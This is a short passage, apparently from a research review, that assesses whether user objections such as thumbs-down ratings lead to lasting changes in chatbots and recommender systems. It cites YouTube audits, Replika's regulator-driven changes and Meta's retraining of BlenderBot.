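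There is much weaker evidence that objecting leads to change that outlasts the conversation. The YouTube audits show that a company can build buttons that alter what an individual user gets later, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how the user behaves. With chatbots, the clearest lasting changes came when the company acted for many users at once, as Replika's developer did under pressure from a regulator and as Meta did when it retrained BlenderBot. No study described here checked whether a fault came back in a person's later conversations after they gave a chatbot's reply a thumbs-down.
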